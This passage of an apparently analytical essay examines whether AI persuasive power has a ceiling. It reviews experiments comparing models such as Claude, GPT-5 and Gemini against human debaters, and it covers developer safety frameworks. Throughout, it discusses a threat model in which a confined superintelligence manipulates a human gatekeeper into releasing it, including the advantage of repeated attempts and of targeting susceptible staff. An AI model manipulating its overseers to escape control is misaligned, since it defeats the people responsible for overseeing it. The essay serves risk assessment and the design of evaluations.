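The two experiments can't be compared directly, because the second assigned every participant an AI that argued against their existing view. But Grok 4 was tested in both, so it can serve as a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, the other three developers' models were all more persuasive relative to Grok 4 in the second experiment than in the first.

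| Developer | Model in August | Lead over Grok 4 (points) | Model in November | Lead over Grok 4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | Gemini 3 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −1.0 | GPT-5 | 3.8 |

These results are consistent with growth, but the margins of error are about as large as the changes or larger. Google's two models also came from different product lines.

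The instructions given to models can change how they rank in such comparisons. When the researchers told GPT-5 only to persuade, it added 20.4 points and ranked first among the four November models. When they told it to rely on information, it added 11.0 points and ranked last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better when told to rely on information. A developer who tests a new model with last year's best instructions could therefore miss most of an increase in its persuasive power.

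### What attitude scales hide and exaggerate

A scale from 0 to 100 leaves little room to move someone who already agrees. In the 2026 comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who started fairly low on the scale and 3.7 among those who started fairly high. They thought the lack of room might explain part of the difference. In the 2025 study, the best combination would move people by an estimated 15.9 points overall, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. As persuaders improve, more of their audience reaches the top of the scale, so the average shift can level off while their power to get people to act is still growing.

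Other measures exaggerate growth. Chen and colleagues turned a five-point scale into a yes-or-no measure, so someone who moved from neutral to mild agreement counted as persuaded. A slightly better model could then persuade many more people by this measure, just by moving undecided people one step.

A small rise in the average change of opinion can also hide a larger rise in the rare extreme changes that might lead a gatekeeper to release the system. Suppose individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a gatekeeper will release the system only after moving at least 60 points. If the average change is 14 points, about one gatekeeper in 930 moves that far. If the average rises by 3.2 points, the predicted gain from 100 times the computation, about one in 460 does, so an increase of less than a quarter in the average roughly doubles the number of releases.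 The standard deviation and the 60 points are invented, and real changes may not follow a bell curve, but a small rise in the average can have a similar effect whenever success depends on unusually large changes.

### Reasons to expect a ceiling

People are hard to predict, and a speaker who can't predict a listener can't steer them precisely. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a contest in which 160 research teams tried to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades from thousands of facts about each family. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple model that used four facts. If much of what people do depends on moods and accidents that aren't recorded, a more intelligent system won't be able to predict it either.

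Unlike those teams, a speaker in a conversation can see each reaction and adjust. A persuader who can keep trying also benefits from unpredictability, because a gatekeeper whose resolve varies will sometimes be easier to persuade. Unpredictability therefore limits how reliably a system can succeed in any one attempt, but it doesn't guarantee that repeated attempts will fail.

Another limit is how much a listener can take in. AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed, so much of its lead seems to have come from the volume of its writing. In a typical conversation, the unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,800 words in 14 minutes. Reading that at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute would take more than half the conversation. If the AI had written nearly twice as much, reading would have taken up all of the participant's time.

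The best answer to this argument is that a more intelligent speaker may need fewer words. If long lists work because they are likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader, a system that could identify that argument could leave out the rest. Today's systems don't clearly show this skill, since the restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. Chen and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that volume matters much. In the conversations they studied, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion, while suggesting practical action had a strong one. These are only correlations, and the AI may have suggested action mostly to people who were already changing their minds.

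Skill also seems to make surprisingly little difference among humans. In the 2026 comparison, random laypeople moved opinions by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3. The highest estimate for any individual, a coached debater, was 9.9. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. If laypeople and elite debaters differ by only about four points, the gap between elite debaters and a superintelligence might be modest too.

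This is perhaps the best evidence for a ceiling, but the range of human ability is a poor guide to what machines can do. The fastest sprinters are less than twice as fast as an ordinary fit adult, which is no basis for predicting the speed of a car. AI has already exceeded the human range in persuasion by doing something no human typist can do.

Prior beliefs also resist change, as the small effects of election campaigns show. Yet among participants in the 2026 comparison who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. Participants could mostly change these opinions without losing anything, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI could change a commitment on which someone's job or safety depends.

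Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their scepticism on that difference. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that in many tests of AI persuasion, participants lose nothing by being persuaded. AI's success in the donation experiment is some evidence against their prediction, but the participants had very little to lose. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their prediction should only partly reassure a gatekeeper, because trained humans sometimes do persuade people to act against their own interests, as the fraudsters who deceived Shan Hanes did.

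Knowing too little about the listener may also limit a speaker's persuasive power. Personal information made little difference in the 2025 study, though Akbulut and colleagues note that findings conflict, and that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile did significantly better in another study. A system would learn more about the gatekeeper over months of conversation, but the gatekeeper's colleagues would also have months to notice what it was doing.

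### Reasons to doubt a ceiling

Nobody has yet trained a system to change one particular person's mind over several weeks. In her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes worried about the long-term influence of assistants and companions that people might talk to every day. She thought persuasive AI could damage society before more general systems arrived. The experiments since then have been too short to show whether she was right about the effects of such long-term use.

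However, training of this kind needs feedback, and a gatekeeper who always refuses provides little. The system would have to learn from smaller signs, such as a warmer tone or a minor concession. Attempts so far have had mixed results. In the 2025 study, training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations produced no significant gain. Using a second model to choose among draft replies worked better, though it helped commercial models much less than open ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the commercial models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much, and they never let the second model choose between different strategies. They regard the gain from this method as a lower bound.

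So far AI has persuaded people by familiar means, mainly facts, examples and requests, but a superintelligence might also find methods that no human has tried. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and it surprised experts with a move that hardly any human would have considered. But Go has exact rules and a final score, so a program can practise against itself. A later version played nearly five million games in three days. The 2025 study had only tens of thousands of conversations to train its selector on, and each took a real person's time. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect far more, and a superintelligence might practise on simulated people, if it could simulate them well enough.

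Outside confinement, a system could gain an advantage without becoming more skilled, by looking for the people most open to its case. A laboratory can take away much of that choice by selecting the gatekeeper and limiting who else talks to the system. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that an AI trying to persuade the public would still have to get past identity checks on the platforms where it would meet people. But every extra user, visitor or reviewer gives the system another person to try to persuade.

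The system may also need to succeed only once, so even a persuader that never improved could be dangerous with enough attempts. A ceiling on persuasive power protects the gatekeeper only if it is below the level at which a determined person very occasionally gives in, and the average effects in these experiments can't show where that level is.

### How developers treat the risk

Google and OpenAI have drawn different conclusions from this uncertainty. Both publish rules for deciding when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the abilities its rules cover. A representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had developed new tests, including some with human participants.

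Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold for manipulation at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model and be likely to cause severe additional harm. Google calls this level exploratory and gives no figure for how large the change must be. It recommends the same security level as for its first cyberattack threshold, and argues against stronger security because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Google has introduced lower warning levels for some other dangers, but not for manipulation.

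This threshold concerns people who misuse a model to manipulate others. Google requires the related safeguards on use only for external releases, so they wouldn't protect an employee who talks to an unreleased model. A separate part of the framework covers models that might be able to get round oversight and undermine human control, and for these Google does assess the risks of internal use. A gatekeeper's problem falls between the two, because the model itself is doing the manipulating and may still be inside the company.

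OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the four categories of risk in its first framework when it published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, but didn't explain which ones it fails. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It now deals with them through rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal.

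OpenAI's reasoning is easier to defend for election propaganda than for a gatekeeper deciding whether to release a superintelligence. A misled electorate can often correct itself later, but the harm from releasing a superintelligence could be severe and irreversible. The measurement criterion is harder to meet, because no existing test closely resembles the gatekeeper's decision. Version 2 commits OpenAI to studying models that deceive people to undermine safeguards, or use social engineering to carry out an attack. OpenAI could examine the manipulation of its own staff as part of that work, but it has set no level of persuasive ability at which it must act.

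### Measurements that could settle more of the question

The simplest improvement would be to repeat one experiment with every new generation of models, keeping the issues, the type of participant and one reference model the same. Researchers should also try several instructions each time, because GPT-5's results varied with the instructions it was given. If adjusted opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a gain of 1.6 points between two models would take about 1,400 people per model, which is well within the size of existing studies. If there is a ceiling, gains would shrink from one generation to the next, even among people whose opinions start with plenty of room to move.

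Those experiments should include a version in which every model writes the same number of words at the same speed. If persuasion comes mainly from volume, newer models should be no more persuasive than older ones under this restriction. If they are still more persuasive, they have become better at choosing what to say, and a limit on reading speed won't hold them back for long.

Researchers could also measure how well each new model predicts how a particular person will respond. If accuracy levels off while the models improve at other tasks, that would support the claim that human responses are too noisy to steer. Conversations with the same people over several weeks would show whether the persuasive effect builds up or settles at a fixed level.

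In the most relevant test, researchers would pay people a substantial sum to keep refusing a model's request, and count how many give in to each generation of model. That count could rise even if newer models shifted average opinion no further than older ones, or it could stay at zero while opinions moved. A count of zero would be only mildly reassuring unless the researchers had run an enormous number of trials.

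None of these tests would include a speaker far more intelligent than its listener. Researchers can imitate that gap by having stronger AIs try to persuade weaker ones and checking whether their success keeps rising as the gap widens. The weaker AI would be an imperfect substitute for a person, but researchers could repeat the same conversation with it many times.
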